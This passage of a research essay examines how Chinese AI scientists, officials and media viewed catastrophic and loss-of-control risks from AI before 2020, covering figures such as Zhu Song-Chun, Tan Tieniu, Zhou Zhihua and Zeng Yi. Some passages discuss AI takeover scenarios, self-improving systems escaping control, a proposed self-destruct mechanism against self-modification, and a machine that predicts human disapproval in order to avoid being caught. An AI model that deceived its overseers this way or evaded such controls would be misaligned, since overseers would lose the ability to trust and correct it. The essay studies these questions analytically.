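Zhu argues on technical grounds that machines lack common sense. In 2015 he took his students to watch a robotics contest near Los Angeles run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The robots drove cars, opened doors and turned off valves. He was impressed until he learned that students in the background were controlling almost every movement. An error of one centimetre could make a robot miss a door handle.

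Zhu contrasted these machines with a wild crow filmed in Japan. The crow drops nuts on a pedestrian crossing, lets cars crack them, and waits for the lights to change before it walks out to eat. It learned this without millions of labelled examples, with a brain less than a hundredth the size of a human one. Zhu wanted AI to be like the crow, and compared the chatbots of the day to parrots, which repeat words without understanding them.

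In his essay, Zhu asks whether real AI is very far away and answers that it isn't necessarily, because the crow proves that a solution exists and researchers need to look for it in the right direction. When a student asked when the separate branches of AI would unite, he replied with two proverbs. In one, a mountain looks close, but a horse will die trying to reach it. In the other, something seems to be at the edge of the sky but is right in front of you. Neither the essay nor his answer supports the view that machines will never equal people.

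Zhu also took the control problem more seriously than his introduction suggests. He describes a closed DARPA meeting where professors from several fields discussed whether robots might threaten human survival, and couldn't agree. He told them that the ancient Chinese had found the answer in the character for virtue, 德, which he reads as a crossroads, a heart and ten watching eyes. He argued that a robot facing a choice should simulate how people would react to each action, and do only what they would accept. To do that, it has to know what people value, which his laboratory tried to infer from behaviour. For example, it recorded which chairs students chose and calculated the forces on six parts of the body to work out what "comfortable" means.

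This is close to what researchers now call alignment, though Zhu had mocked doomsday forecasts a few pages earlier. It has an obvious gap as a safeguard, because a machine that can predict disapproval can use the prediction to avoid being caught. Zhu himself describes a bird that hides its food only when no other animal is looking. He sets aside the possibility that people might deliberately mislead the machine, and he doesn't discuss whether it might deceive them.

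### What Tan Tieniu told the legislators

The most official of these texts is a 2018 lecture to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes many of China's laws. The speaker was Tan Tieniu, a professor of computer vision and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. DigiChina published an English translation that November, titled *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018). Tan divides opinion into an "angel camp", which expects a new industrial revolution, and a "devil camp", which thinks AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons and could cause a third world war.

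Tan says in the lecture that AI can already beat humans at single tasks such as Go and large-scale image recognition, but that general AI is only at its starting stage. He then lists some popular misconceptions, including that AI has reached the level of a five-year-old child, that it is about to overtake human intelligence completely, and that robots will rule the world and enslave people within thirty years.

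All three of these beliefs contain a date or the words "already" or "about to". Tan denies that the takeover is coming soon, but nowhere says that it is impossible. He calls all-round human-level intelligence in machines the "grand ultimate goal" of AI and describes the move from specialised to general AI as an inevitable trend. Anyone who holds both views already accepts most of the premises a worried scientist needs to begin arguing that AI is a risk.

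Tan also told the legislators about AI's risks. He described *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report in which 14 institutions, including Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI, warned of digital, physical and political dangers. He mentioned the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of 23 guidelines that researchers had signed, and said that China lagged behind on AI law and risk management. In the translation, his list of possible social problems begins with "loss of control over security". He was probably not thinking of machines that escape human control, since the examples that follow are robots with legal personhood, privacy, copyright, discrimination and driverless cars.

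Tan worried much more about a bubble. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, he said, the public came to believe that AI could do anything, and local governments and investors "swarmed like bees" into the industry. Earlier slumps in AI research had followed unrealistic goals, so Tan wanted scientists to clear up the public's misunderstanding and panic. As a senior official of a research body, he was asking legislators to fund basic science for the long term, and exaggerated hopes or fears could have damaged that request. He may have been sincere, but the lecture shows what he thought legislators should hear, which may not be everything he believed.

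### Anxiety about what?

Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, studied at Tsinghua and earned his doctorates in the United States, according to Caixin's *邢波(Eric P. Xing)*. At the 2018 Harvard China Forum he reportedly said that AI was in its infancy and that excessive anxiety was unnecessary, but the remark is poor evidence that he dismissed the risk of catastrophe. The source is Alibaba Cloud's *Carnegie Mellon Professor Biopo*, an unsigned machine translation that garbles his name, and no reliable original has been found. If the wording is right, he then said that much work requires valuable human thinking and is hard to replace, which suggests that he was reassuring people about their jobs.

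The newspaper Wenhui Bao reported a July 2017 debate in Shanghai under a headline that set two humanities scholars against two natural scientists. According to the report, Wei Hui, one of the scientists, said that people seriously underestimate the complexity of human intelligence and discover it only when they try to simulate it. This is a version of the argument from narrow systems, and it leaves open whether a successful simulation would be safe.

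Yu Hai, one of the humanities scholars, went further and rejected the historian Yuval Noah Harari's prediction in Beijing that inorganic beings would gradually replace organic ones. When an engineer asked him about Harari, in an exchange that Wenhui Bao (2017) printed the next day, Yu agreed that machines had intelligence but no consciousness, but he argued that only a conscious machine could end humanity. In his view, a machine without heart or lungs can't understand why people are happy or angry, or why they love *Hamlet*.

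Yu added that nobody could say whether scientists might one day give machines a human kind of "heart", but he trusted that future people would not let their own creation destroy them. This second argument depends on everyone who could build such a machine recognising the danger in time and holding back.

He Qing, one of four AI specialists on a popular-science panel in early 2018, also based his argument on consciousness. He defined intelligence as the ability to choose actions independently in uncertain conditions, and considered consciousness a separate thing that existing systems could not produce. He therefore rejected the idea of AI ruling or destroying humanity, though he was willing to reconsider in thirty years. Another panellist, Liu Feng, saw no scientific route to an independent machine consciousness and said that any conflict would be between groups of people.

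Chen Xiaoliang, who had founded an AI company, disagreed with them on the spot. He said a system doesn't need to be conscious to ruin someone by destroying their wealth, and gave high-frequency trading as an example. If AI came to concentrate control of finance, self-driving cars and smart homes in one place, he said, the damage might have nothing to do with whether it was conscious.

Chen was right by He's own definition, because a system that acts independently in uncertain conditions can already do things its owners didn't intend and can't easily stop. The exchange also shows that the reply to the consciousness argument was available to a general audience in Chinese by 2018.

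### Five arguments and what they deny

| Argument | Who used it | What it denies, if it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Current systems are narrow | Wang, Zhu, Tan, Wei | That the danger is near |
| The forecasters lack expertise | Wang, Zhu | That their forecasts deserve attention |
| Hype will bring another collapse in funding | Zhu, Tan | That public alarm is wise now |
| Machines lack consciousness or will | Yu, He, Liu | That the danger exists, for as long as they lack it |
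| Present harms matter more | Tan, by emphasis | That the danger deserves attention now |

Of the five arguments, only the one from consciousness is meant to show that there is no danger, and it is the weakest. The argument from narrow systems was the most common and had the best evidence at the time.

The complaint about expertise was reasonable advice for newspaper readers, and Zhu was surely entitled to be annoyed when journalists treated a cosmologist as an authority on machine learning. But it was a circular reason to set the subject aside, because the people with the right expertise were declining to study it. Wang reports with approval that nobody in mainstream AI worked on the singularity, so anyone who wrote about it was almost by definition an outsider.

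The fear of a funding collapse came from experience. Zhu dates his first disappointment with AI to a course he took as a student in the late 1980s, just before a slump that he says lasted almost thirty years. He also thought the 2015 robot contest had halted major American robotics projects for a time, because members of Congress saw the robots and assumed the problem was solved. But his example and Tan's both involve exaggerated success, and neither shows fear of AI leading a government to cut research. Zhu and Tan treated predictions of doom as another form of exaggeration. That is fair when a prediction includes a date, but less fair when someone says only that the outcome is uncertain.

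Tan only implies that present harms matter more, through the space he gives them. The investor Kai-Fu Lee said so outright in a June 2017 newspaper column that named economic imbalance and shifts in global power as the greatest threats from AI.

### From "not near" to "not worth studying"

Wang's forecast covered ten years and Tan's covered thirty. Even if both were correct, it wouldn't follow that nobody should study how to control very capable machines, unless the work would take less time than remained or would be useless if done early.

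In his lecture, Tan praised Geoffrey Hinton for studying neural networks for thirty years before they produced results, and told the legislators to be patient with basic research. If learning to build such machines can take thirty years, learning to control them might too, so a deadline thirty years away would leave little time to spare. Tan applied this patience to general AI, which he called a medium- and long-term task that deserved immediate support, but not to the question of what people would do with it once they had it.

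A low probability doesn't justify dismissing the risk. Chen Lijun and Chen Xiaoru (2018), at a software college in Guangzhou, give the usual reason in a conference paper: AI's potential damage is so great that people should take it very seriously even if it is unlikely. They were not leading figures, so their paper isn't evidence of what leading figures thought, but it shows that a Chinese reader could find the argument in print.

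A better defence of the step, which none of the dismissive texts spells out, is that in 2015 nobody knew what a dangerously capable system would look like, so research on the wrong design might have taught very little. Cai Xiongshan, another member of the 2018 panel, came closest to this argument when he repeated the comparison between fearing AI and fearing overpopulation on Mars. Researchers were also scarce. Tan cites an estimate of just over 50,000 AI professionals in China, compared with more than 850,000 in the United States. These are good reasons to put only a few people on the problem, but not to neglect it entirely, and Zhu's experiments with chairs suggest that some early work on human values was possible with modest resources.

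Others accepted the long timescale but did not see it as a reason to wait. In November 2019 the former diplomat Fu Ying told a forum in Beijing that, as everyone knew, superintelligent AI was still very far off. In the published text of her remarks, she goes on to say that AI already surpasses people in some fields, that the range of those fields is growing fast, and that China and the United States have a greater responsibility than other countries to think about the future.

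### The same arguments in the West

Wang and Xing worked in Pittsburgh and Zhu in Los Angeles. Their audience was largely Chinese, but their daily colleagues were American, so conditions in China alone probably don't explain their opinions.

English-language writers made the same points at the time. The World Economic Forum's *No, the robots are not about to rise up and destroy us all* (2016) calls human-like machine intelligence "a very long-term project". A few months later, Schmidt and Thrun (2016), two of the best-known figures in American technology, published *Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence*. Brooks (2017), a roboticist, complained of "hysteria" about how powerful AI would become and how quickly. He praised Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, for arguing against the idea that AI posed an existential threat.

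Zhu was irritated by famous outsiders, and *Why Henry Kissinger--or Anyone Else--Shouldn't Fear AI* (Carone, 2018) similarly objects to misinformed pronouncements by well-known people. *Worried about AI taking over the world?* (Vasilaki, 2018) says plainly that people should not be afraid and calls the assumptions behind the fear unscientific, much as Wang had. The scientist Richard Socher, profiled by Pressman and Lashinsky (2017), was unconcerned about an AI takeover but took AI's nearer effects seriously, which was roughly Tan's position.

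Chinese scientists were therefore not alone in dismissing the risk. But in the West, a few prominent AI researchers, such as Russell, argued loudly and often that it should be taken seriously. The main question about China is why so few prominent researchers there did the same.

### How far a few texts can be trusted

These arguments were respectable enough to appear in a professional society's magazine and in a lecture to national legislators, but the texts can't establish what share of Chinese AI researchers agreed, since most published nothing on the question.

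The texts are also not fully independent. Zhu's essay is based on a lecture that Tan and a colleague asked him to give, and he thanks Tan in print. The two scientists knew each other and shared a dislike of hype, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

Wang's statement that mainstream AI research had never recognised the singularity comes closest, among the sources here, to describing the view of the whole profession. It is probably right about Kurzweil's theory, but he wrote it as a student in Pittsburgh, in a piece meant to persuade. In 2017 the Chinese journal Science & Technology Review ran an item on whether AI threatens humanity and described opinion as polarised, so at least one scientific editor in China didn't think the question was settled.

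## Early warnings from Chinese thinkers and official bodies

Before 2020, a small number of people in China wrote or spoke about machines that might escape human control or end human history, and a few official documents touched on the idea. Concordia's claim allows for exceptions, so a handful of warnings can't refute it. The warnings would cast doubt on the claim only if they came from many senior scientists or if colleagues took them up.

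### Huang Tiejun's "superbrain"

Huang Tiejun told the GAITC panel in 2017 that strong AI was the ultimate goal of his field. He had already given his reasons in a 2015 article, which described a "superbrain", a machine that would match or surpass the human brain. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* sets out his argument in some detail.

Huang saw no fundamental barrier to building such a machine. Engineers could copy the brain physically or simulate it on a computer, and exponential progress in technology would help them. The machine would have several advantages over a biological brain. Electronic parts can in principle be smaller and faster than neurons, and machines have a growing stock of data to learn from. A machine could also run without rest, cooperate with any number of others, and improve its own design repeatedly.

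Huang listed repeated self-improvement among the reasons to expect success. It is also central to many arguments for fearing superintelligence, since a system that keeps getting better at improving itself could soon surpass its makers.

He wrote that people would know within ten years, by 2025, whether machines could ever surpass them. Tse (2019), in *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI*, the slides of a talk he gave that January, quotes Huang's reaction to an open letter on AI that Hawking and Musk had signed. Huang said that it would happen within 15 to 30 years, "optimistically speaking". He apparently meant the arrival of human-level machines, because his forecasts for AGI have stayed close to 2045 ever since. His use of "optimistically" for an early arrival suggests that he did not fear such machines.

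Huang hoped that a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humans, and that people could overcome their physical limits and join its "even more magnificent" evolution. He admitted that he might be too optimistic, and that it remained to be seen whether people would meet angels or devils. He closed with a classical Chinese rendering of Alan Turing's remark that we can see only a short distance ahead but can see plenty that needs to be done.

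This is a very slight warning. The hope that a more intelligent mind would also be kinder needs to be argued for, because intelligence can serve cruel aims as well as generous ones. Huang also saw merging with machines as progress, so he may not have considered the end of humanity in its present form a loss. But the article shows that he had thought of a bad outcome by 2015, so he can't have been silent about danger on the 2017 panel simply because it had never occurred to him.

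Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, sounded more worried that year. He said everyone expected the step from strong AI to superintelligence to be very fast, with forecasts ranging from two to thirty years. He thought that if people lost control, it would happen at the stage of strong AI, and that they would have no control left by the time of superintelligence. He illustrated the process with the film *Lucy*, whose heroine's mind expands faster and faster.

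The executive summary of *New report on the state of AI safety in China* dates the first worries among leading experts to 2016. The Chinese academics Huang and Jiang discussed the subject a little earlier, but this does little to undermine that date, because Jiang was not an AI scientist and Huang was hardly worried.

### Zhao Tingyang's safety conditions

The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published a long essay on AI in 2018. Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford, covered the essay in a full issue of his newsletter of translations from Chinese. The issue's title, *The Bostrom of China*, compares Zhao to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

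Zhao separates near-term from long-term risks. In the near term, he worries about unemployment, AI weapons and people becoming estranged from one another. He also discusses a paradox about self-driving cars, which he distinguishes from the trolley problem. He treats superintelligence as an existential risk. In a passage that Tse quotes, Zhao concedes that superintelligence may still be some time away but says that people have reason to prepare in advance, because AI could bring "the irreversible end of humanity", or at least of human history.

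In the same year, Tan Tieniu told legislators that robots would not enslave people within thirty years. Zhao's essay is compatible with that forecast, because he was asking what people should do with the time they had.

He sets out several conditions for safety. One is practically unlimited energy, for example from extremely efficient solar power, so that humans and superintelligent machines would not have to compete for it. This would remove one cause of conflict, but a machine might still compete for land or raw materials, or resist being switched off.

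Zhao also sets a technical condition, that designers build in a kind of bomb that destroys an AI system if it tries to modify its own programming. This would forbid the self-improvement that Huang was counting on. The bomb would be hard to keep out of reach of a system cleverer than the people who installed it. Designers would also have to decide which changes should set it off, since a system that learns is always changing. And the bomb would not protect against a system whose goals were harmful from the start.

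Zhao's remaining condition is a new world order based on his theory of *tianxia* (天下), "all under heaven", in which the whole world forms one political community. This is by far the hardest condition to meet, but it addresses a problem that the others leave open. Engineering can't remove a government's incentive to leave out the bomb if it fears falling behind its rivals.

Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay. A professor of political philosophy then told him that Zhao was very influential in China and that she often read him. Zhao later published a 155-page book on the subject in 2022, which Xuejian Zhou reviews in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*.

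Zhao's reputation, however, was in philosophy. William Yang Wang and Zhu Song-Chun had complained about famous outsiders who predicted doom without having worked on AI, and an AI scientist who agreed with them could have dismissed Zhao as easily as Hawking. The essay is good evidence that the subject had reached a leading figure in the Chinese humanities, but it provides little evidence of what researchers in AI laboratories thought.

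### Zhou Zhihua's case for leaving strong AI alone

In a 2018 essay on strong AI, Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, gave the starkest warning that any Chinese scientist of his rank is known to have published before 2020. In Tse's translation, he writes that humanity will probably face "the greatest survival crisis" on the day strong AI emerges. He concludes that serious AI researchers who really believe their efforts will produce results "should not touch strong AI".

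Zhou's argument rests on the judgement that success in building strong AI would probably endanger everyone, and on an unstated moral premise that researchers share responsibility for what their work brings about. Together, these give a researcher who expects to succeed a very strong reason to stop. They don't give the same reason to a researcher who expects to fail, but it is hard to see why a serious scientist would spend a career on something that won't work. Tse's quotation covers only researchers who expect success. The point about those who expect failure is an inference from the word "serious". If the inference is right, Zhou thought research on strong AI was either dangerous or pointless.

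Wang and Tan reassured their audiences that human-level machines were a long way off. Zhou's conclusion doesn't depend on any forecast, so he could agree with them about the timing.

The obvious objection to Zhou Zhihua's advice is that one researcher's restraint achieves little if others carry on, as people at several Chinese companies were doing. Tse's slides quote Yao Xing, a vice-president of Tencent, as saying that AGI was one of three strategic directions for the company's AI laboratory and that games were the most important path to it. Horizon Robotics employed a chief scientist for general AI, and Zhou Bowen of JD.com listed seven technical challenges to overcome on the way from narrow AI to AGI. A scientist who took Zhou Zhihua's advice might only have left the work to people who worried less. His argument can still hold if abstaining is a duty whatever others do, or if enough researchers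 abstain together to slow the work down.

It is also unclear what Zhou meant by "strong AI". If he meant a conscious machine, as many Chinese writers of the time did, a researcher could have agreed with his whole essay and still gone on building ever more capable systems without consciousness. Most people who worry about loss of control today have such systems in mind.

If "touch" includes studying how to control strong AI, following Zhou's advice would also have left no one in the field preparing for it, which he may not have wanted. Wang had approved of mainstream AI's neglect of the singularity, and Zhou's readers could have neglected the subject out of alarm. Zhou's essay was therefore an unlikely starting point for a research programme.

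Huang had called building strong AI the most worthwhile thing he could do with his life, and Zhou was telling people like him to stop. Neither Tse's slides nor Concordia's executive summary mentions any reply to Zhou, but both are so short that the omission is only weak evidence that there was none.

### Two white papers on standards

The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a government institute that works on technical standards, published a white paper on AI standardisation in 2018. The white paper says that regulators must assess AI systems that directly affect human safety and "may constitute threats to humans". Concordia, in its 2023 report, takes this as a sign that CESI took a broad view of threats.

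The wording is broad enough to cover a superintelligence, but it would also cover a surgical robot or a driverless lorry, which are more likely what was meant in a paper on standards. The sentence appears in a single subsection, 4.5.7, of the paper, which was written to survey the standards that China's AI industry might need.

TC260, the committee responsible for China's information-security standards, was more specific in its 2019 white paper on AI safety/security. The white paper warns about "emergence" (涌现性), the appearance of behaviour that nobody designed into a system. It says emergence can worsen the "black box" problem, making it even harder to work out how an algorithm reaches its results. It also says that an algorithm's autonomy can lead to "self-improvement".

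This is better evidence than the CESI sentence because it describes a way people could lose control of a system. The drafters listed as a risk something Huang had listed as an advantage. But the remark is in a fourth-level subsection (3.2.1.3), and it could apply to systems far less intelligent than humans, such as a trading program that adjusts itself in ways its owners can't follow.

A third official text, a 2018 white paper on AI safety/security quoted by Tse, calls for China to work with other countries on hidden safety risks such as black-box algorithms and bias, and to make AI decisions more robust. It then says that this work should promote the development of AI from narrow to general intelligence. Someone searching for keywords could easily mistake this for a warning about general AI, but the white paper presents general AI as something China gains by solving the safety problems.

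White papers of this kind are not binding, and the effect on standards seems to have been small. According to Concordia's summary, Chinese AI safety standards in 2023 were still mostly about security and robustness, although the country's top AI standards body referred to alignment in a document that year.

### The last of fifteen principles

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released on May 25, 2019, is the only one of these institutional documents that mentions superintelligence. It has seven principles on research and development, three on use and five on governance. Most of them cover the usual subjects of AI ethics, such as privacy, fairness, consent and jobs.

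The fifteenth and last, "Long-term Planning", encourages continuous research on the "potential risks of Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence". A second sentence asks for "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial to society and nature. The two sentences make up about a fifteenth of the text. The introduction gives long-term planning more prominence, listing it alongside research, use and governance as one of the document's subjects. But it has no section of its own, and the text doesn't name any of the risks or suggest who should do or fund the research.

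Two other principles are somewhat relevant to the danger. One calls for continuous efforts to make AI systems more reliable and controllable. The other calls for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race", a concern similar to the common Western worry that competing developers will neglect safety.

Concordia's summary calls the ethics principles that Chinese laboratories began to release in 2018 "fairly general", but at least one company, Tencent, had already mentioned superintelligence. Tse's slides include a Tencent principle about ensuring that any future AGI or artificial superintelligence "serves the interests of humanity". Jason Si, then head of Tencent's research institute, set out the company's approach in a speech in December 2018. *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), a commentary published by the Chinese technology news site TechNode, describes the speech as the most comprehensive public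 discussion of AI principles to come out of China.

Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent all endorsed the principles. The endorsements show that the fifteenth principle, on the risks of superintelligence, was uncontroversial enough for all of these institutions to accept. The endorsements don't show specific support for that principle, because an institution that cared only about privacy or open platforms would have signed the same text.

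TechNode notes that the State Council neither wrote nor endorsed the principles, but thinks the Ministry of Science and Technology, which backs BAAI, very likely approved them. If so, the ministry accepted a call for research into the risks of superintelligence in May. In October its vice-minister, Li Meng, told the first BAAI conference that people who expected strong AI soon were deifying the technology and frightening themselves. These positions are consistent, since the ministry could fund research on a remote danger while discouraging alarm about it. But young researchers choosing a subject would probably have paid more attention to Li's remarks.

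The press paid little attention to the last principle. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) covers privacy, social risks, inclusiveness and employment, but not AGI or superintelligence. TechNode gives them half a sentence, as a sign that the Beijing text had more substance than the bland principles the OECD had issued a few days earlier. TechNode's main criticism was that the Beijing principles, like earlier ones, lacked concrete and technical detail about how to build AI that follows the stated values. It added that the Chinese government's use of AI to monitor its citizens, especially ethnic minorities, made the principles hard to take seriously. That October, a German data protection journal reprinted the text, including the last principle, as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019).

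### Zeng Yi's part

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, led the drafting. His own research aimed to build "brain-inspired" AGI, one of the technologies whose risks he wanted people to study. According to his biography in the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019), a booklet for the conference where Tse spoke, he hoped to create "Beneficial Brain-inspired Conscious Living Becomings".

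The phrase could have come from Huang, but Zeng did much more about the risks. He had already produced the Harmonious AI Principles. Under one of these, designers should avoid known and potential safety problems for people and for the AI systems themselves. He had also started Linking AI Principles, a project that collects such statements from around the world, so he must have known the foreign texts well when he drafted the Beijing principles. Tse quotes him as saying that his teaching was meant to help students "prevent existential and potential risks".

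Zeng taught Chinese students about existential risk before the principles came out, and he would hardly have done that to impress foreigners. The fifteenth principle is weaker evidence of sincere concern, because it could have been written for foreigners. BAAI published the text in English as well as Chinese, and Zeng told Xinhua that it reflected a "willingness to create a dialogue with the international society". *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* rejects a similar suspicion about later statements because scientists mostly made them in Chinese, to Chinese audiences. That argument is less convincing for the principles, whose drafters openly sought foreign readers.

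Zeng was also close to policy. New America's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* lists him, Huang and Zhou Bowen as members of the national expert committee that issued its own principles in June 2019. In the English version from the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019), one of the aims is to "ensure the safety, reliability and controllability of AI". Sheehan usually reads a nearly identical official phrase as referring to national security, so this wording alone can't show that Zeng had persuaded the committee of anything.

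### What a sympathetic search could find

Tse's slides on existential risk suggest that few leading Chinese AI scientists had published warnings about it. He was trying to convince a conference on AGI safety that China could be a partner, so he had reason to look hard for such warnings. The slides quote only Zhou Zhihua, Zhao and Zeng, of whom Zhao was a philosopher and Zeng was describing his teaching. A talk has limited room for quotations, and Tse may have missed some, but if a dozen leading AI scientists had published warnings like Zhou's, he would have had good reason to quote more of them.

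At least seven people who worked in China attended that conference, held in Puerto Rico in January 2019, which is more than one would expect if the subject had been unknown there. Three of them, including Si, came from Tencent's research institute and worked mainly on law and policy. Another of the three, Cai Xiongshan, had compared fearing AI to fearing overpopulation on Mars, so attending was not a sign of alarm. Su Hang of Tsinghua worked on making AI interpretable and robust. Only one of the seven, Zhu Xiaohu, the founder of a company that taught AI, described his research as being about AGI safety. He had begun that work in 2016 and had translated several articles on the subject from DeepMind, OpenAI and Oxford.

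These warnings led to little research in China before 2020. BAAI's principles encouraged work on the risks of superintelligence, but according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, BAAI itself has not become a major producer of safety research. The same essay calls the 2021 paper by Gao Wen, Huang and their colleagues one of the earliest substantial discussions of AGI by Chinese researchers, which suggests that neither Zhou's essay nor the Beijing principles had given rise to a literature. In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and colleagues also recall that fewer people recognised or discussed strong AI and AGI in 2021 than in 2023, when they published their results.

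This evidence shows that some Chinese thinkers discussed the subject before GPT-3, but it is consistent with Concordia's statement that worried experts were exceptions. Zhou is the strongest evidence against that statement, because one warning from a scientist of his rank counts for more than several from people outside the field. Still, a subject is mainstream only if leading scientists comment on it regularly, and among AI scientists before 2020 only Zeng came close to doing that.

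Zeng also continued to work on AI safety, and by November 2025 he was dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* (2025). In China Daily's *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (2026), he explains to a commentator from the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, why safety should come first.

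## What media coverage and surveys show

Few AI scientists took up the warnings of Zhou Zhihua and Zhao Tingyang, but from 2015 to 2017 large numbers of Chinese readers bought, shared and argued about accounts of machines replacing people. Most of the best-known accounts came from abroad.

### A shared essay and a bestselling historian

The translation of Tim Urban's essay on superintelligence that circulated on WeChat in February 2015 had a bolder title than the original. The new title said that AI had reached the singularity and that the essay offered "the strongest argument" in three parts. The evidence that it spread widely comes from William Yang Wang, who wrote his column to rebut it and gives no view count. Critics have some reason to exaggerate the reach of what they attack, but Wang is unlikely to have written four pages for a national magazine about an essay that nobody had seen.

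The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari's 2016 lecture in Beijing drew thousands of people and was like a concert, according to Wang Kaihao's China Daily article *In a tech world* (2017). CITIC Press then published the Chinese edition of Harari's *Homo Deus*, which Wang presents as a book about the threats posed by technology. In May 2017 the book topped China's non-fiction bestseller list and his earlier *Sapiens* was third, according to the Italian essay *Leggere il futuro nella Cina di oggi*.

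Harari spoke in Beijing again on July 6, 2017. Two days later the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao held a public lecture on AI, and its account of the questions gives some idea of what educated readers were thinking about. A personnel manager said robot arms had helped a solar-panel factory in Hangzhou cut one workshop from more than 300 workers to 80. Someone who knew the television series *Black Mirror* asked whether people would move their minds into machines that never die. An aerospace employee suggested that humans and machines could evolve together, and Jiang Xiaoyuan replied that merging might only be a gentle way of being wiped out.

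A reporter from the newspaper asked why anyone should expect science to do more good than harm. Lin Longnian, another speaker, answered that people had invented weapons of mass destruction and were still here. Their survival offers little reassurance, because nobody would be left to ask the question if humanity had destroyed itself.

Wei Hui, the computer scientist who gave the main lecture, listed four social risks of AI: unequal ownership of the technology, lost jobs, leaks of private data, and 技术失控, "technology out of control". Chinese experts now use the same word, 失控, for loss of control, but Wei's examples were drones and driverless cars, so he was talking about accidents and hacking.

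Academic work did not keep pace with this public interest. A November 2017 commentary in Sixth Tone noted that the public was clearly eager to learn about AI's effects, but said that the philosophy of AI had yet to catch on in China and that Chinese scholars did a poor job of combining the humanities with the sciences.

### What the press wrote about

Warnings were a small part of what Chinese readers saw about AI, but some were published. The popular-science outlet Zhishifenzi, for example, ran the full text of Hawking's GMIC speech within about a week.

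The Chinese press followed AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol closely in March 2016 and was more likely than the American press to present the program as unthreatening. Different ideas about Go may explain some of the difference. Caixin's *Language Brouhaha Overshadows Champ’s Loss to Machine at Game of Go* (2017) reports that after Ke Jie lost his second game in May 2017, the debate about man and machine soon turned into one about nationalism and cultural pride. AlphaGo may have frightened a few scientists, but most newspaper coverage focused on things other than its dangers.

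In *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?*, Zeng, Chang and Schäfer (2020) analysed 140,000 articles about AI that appeared between 2015 and 2018 on WeChat and on the website of the Party newspaper People's Daily. Coverage on the two platforms was similar, although the researchers had assumed that WeChat authors would challenge the official view. Companies and government agencies dominated both, most articles discussed AI's economic potential, and the tone was strongly positive, with little critical debate.

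This finding is compatible with the success of Urban's essay. If only one article in a hundred had been about catastrophe, that would still have been 1,400 articles, enough to alarm many people without changing the overall pattern of coverage. But the finding does mean that a Chinese scientist who read the news in 2017 would have seen AI presented mainly as an economic opportunity, and would have felt little pressure from journalists to say whether it was dangerous.

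Official media could be harsh about AI when it affected the Party's own work. The China Story's *Arguing with Robots* describes a 2017 People's Daily commentary which complained that the news app Toutiao's algorithm chose stories only for their power to attract attention. One user liked the app because it kept state media out of his news feed. The commentator was worried about control over what people read, rather than control over AI itself.

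Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, searched WeChat and the question-and-answer site Zhihu for texts published up to the end of 2020 that mentioned "AI ethics" or "AI morality", where worry should have been easiest to find. After removing duplicates, advertisements and plain news reports, they had 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu answers. They sorted each text by its author, its foreign references and up to three hopes or concerns.

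Researchers wrote 47 per cent of the WeChat articles, and Zeng Yi and the roboticist Chen Xiaoping were among the most prolific. Members of the general public wrote 65 per cent of the answers on Zhihu. The study is therefore a rough test of whether scholars and lay people worried about the same things.

| Concern | Share of concerns on WeChat | Share of concerns on Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and legal status | 18.1% | 4.1% |
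| Privacy | 16.5% | 2.9% |
| Bias and discrimination | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| "Concerns for humanity" | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Employment | 8.0% | 11.7% |

The category "concerns for humanity" includes the fear that AI will surpass and threaten people, but also that it will make life lonelier or make nursing and teaching less personal. Fear of catastrophe therefore made up less than about a tenth of the concerns on either Zhihu or WeChat, in texts that Mao and Shi-Kupfer selected because they were about ethics. Science fiction scenarios were especially common among Zhihu users before 2018. The scholars, companies and journalists on WeChat wrote more about who is liable when a system fails.

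WeChat authors often cited foreign books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Harari's *Homo Deus*, while Zhihu users were more likely to mention *The Matrix*. So at least some of the Chinese academics who wrote about AI ethics before 2021 knew the leading book on superintelligence and still gave most of their attention to other problems. Citing Bostrom doesn't mean agreeing with him, though, and most of these authors specialized in ethics and governance rather than building AI systems.

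Jobs and daily life have remained the main subjects of Chinese reporting on AI. Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?*, written after generative AI arrived, counts dozens of investigations into how the technology affects people's lives and work.

### Four Western essays in the Chinese media

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) describes more recent discussion in China. Its author, then a fellow at GovAI, collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed at least one of four Western essays predicting superintelligent AI within a few years.

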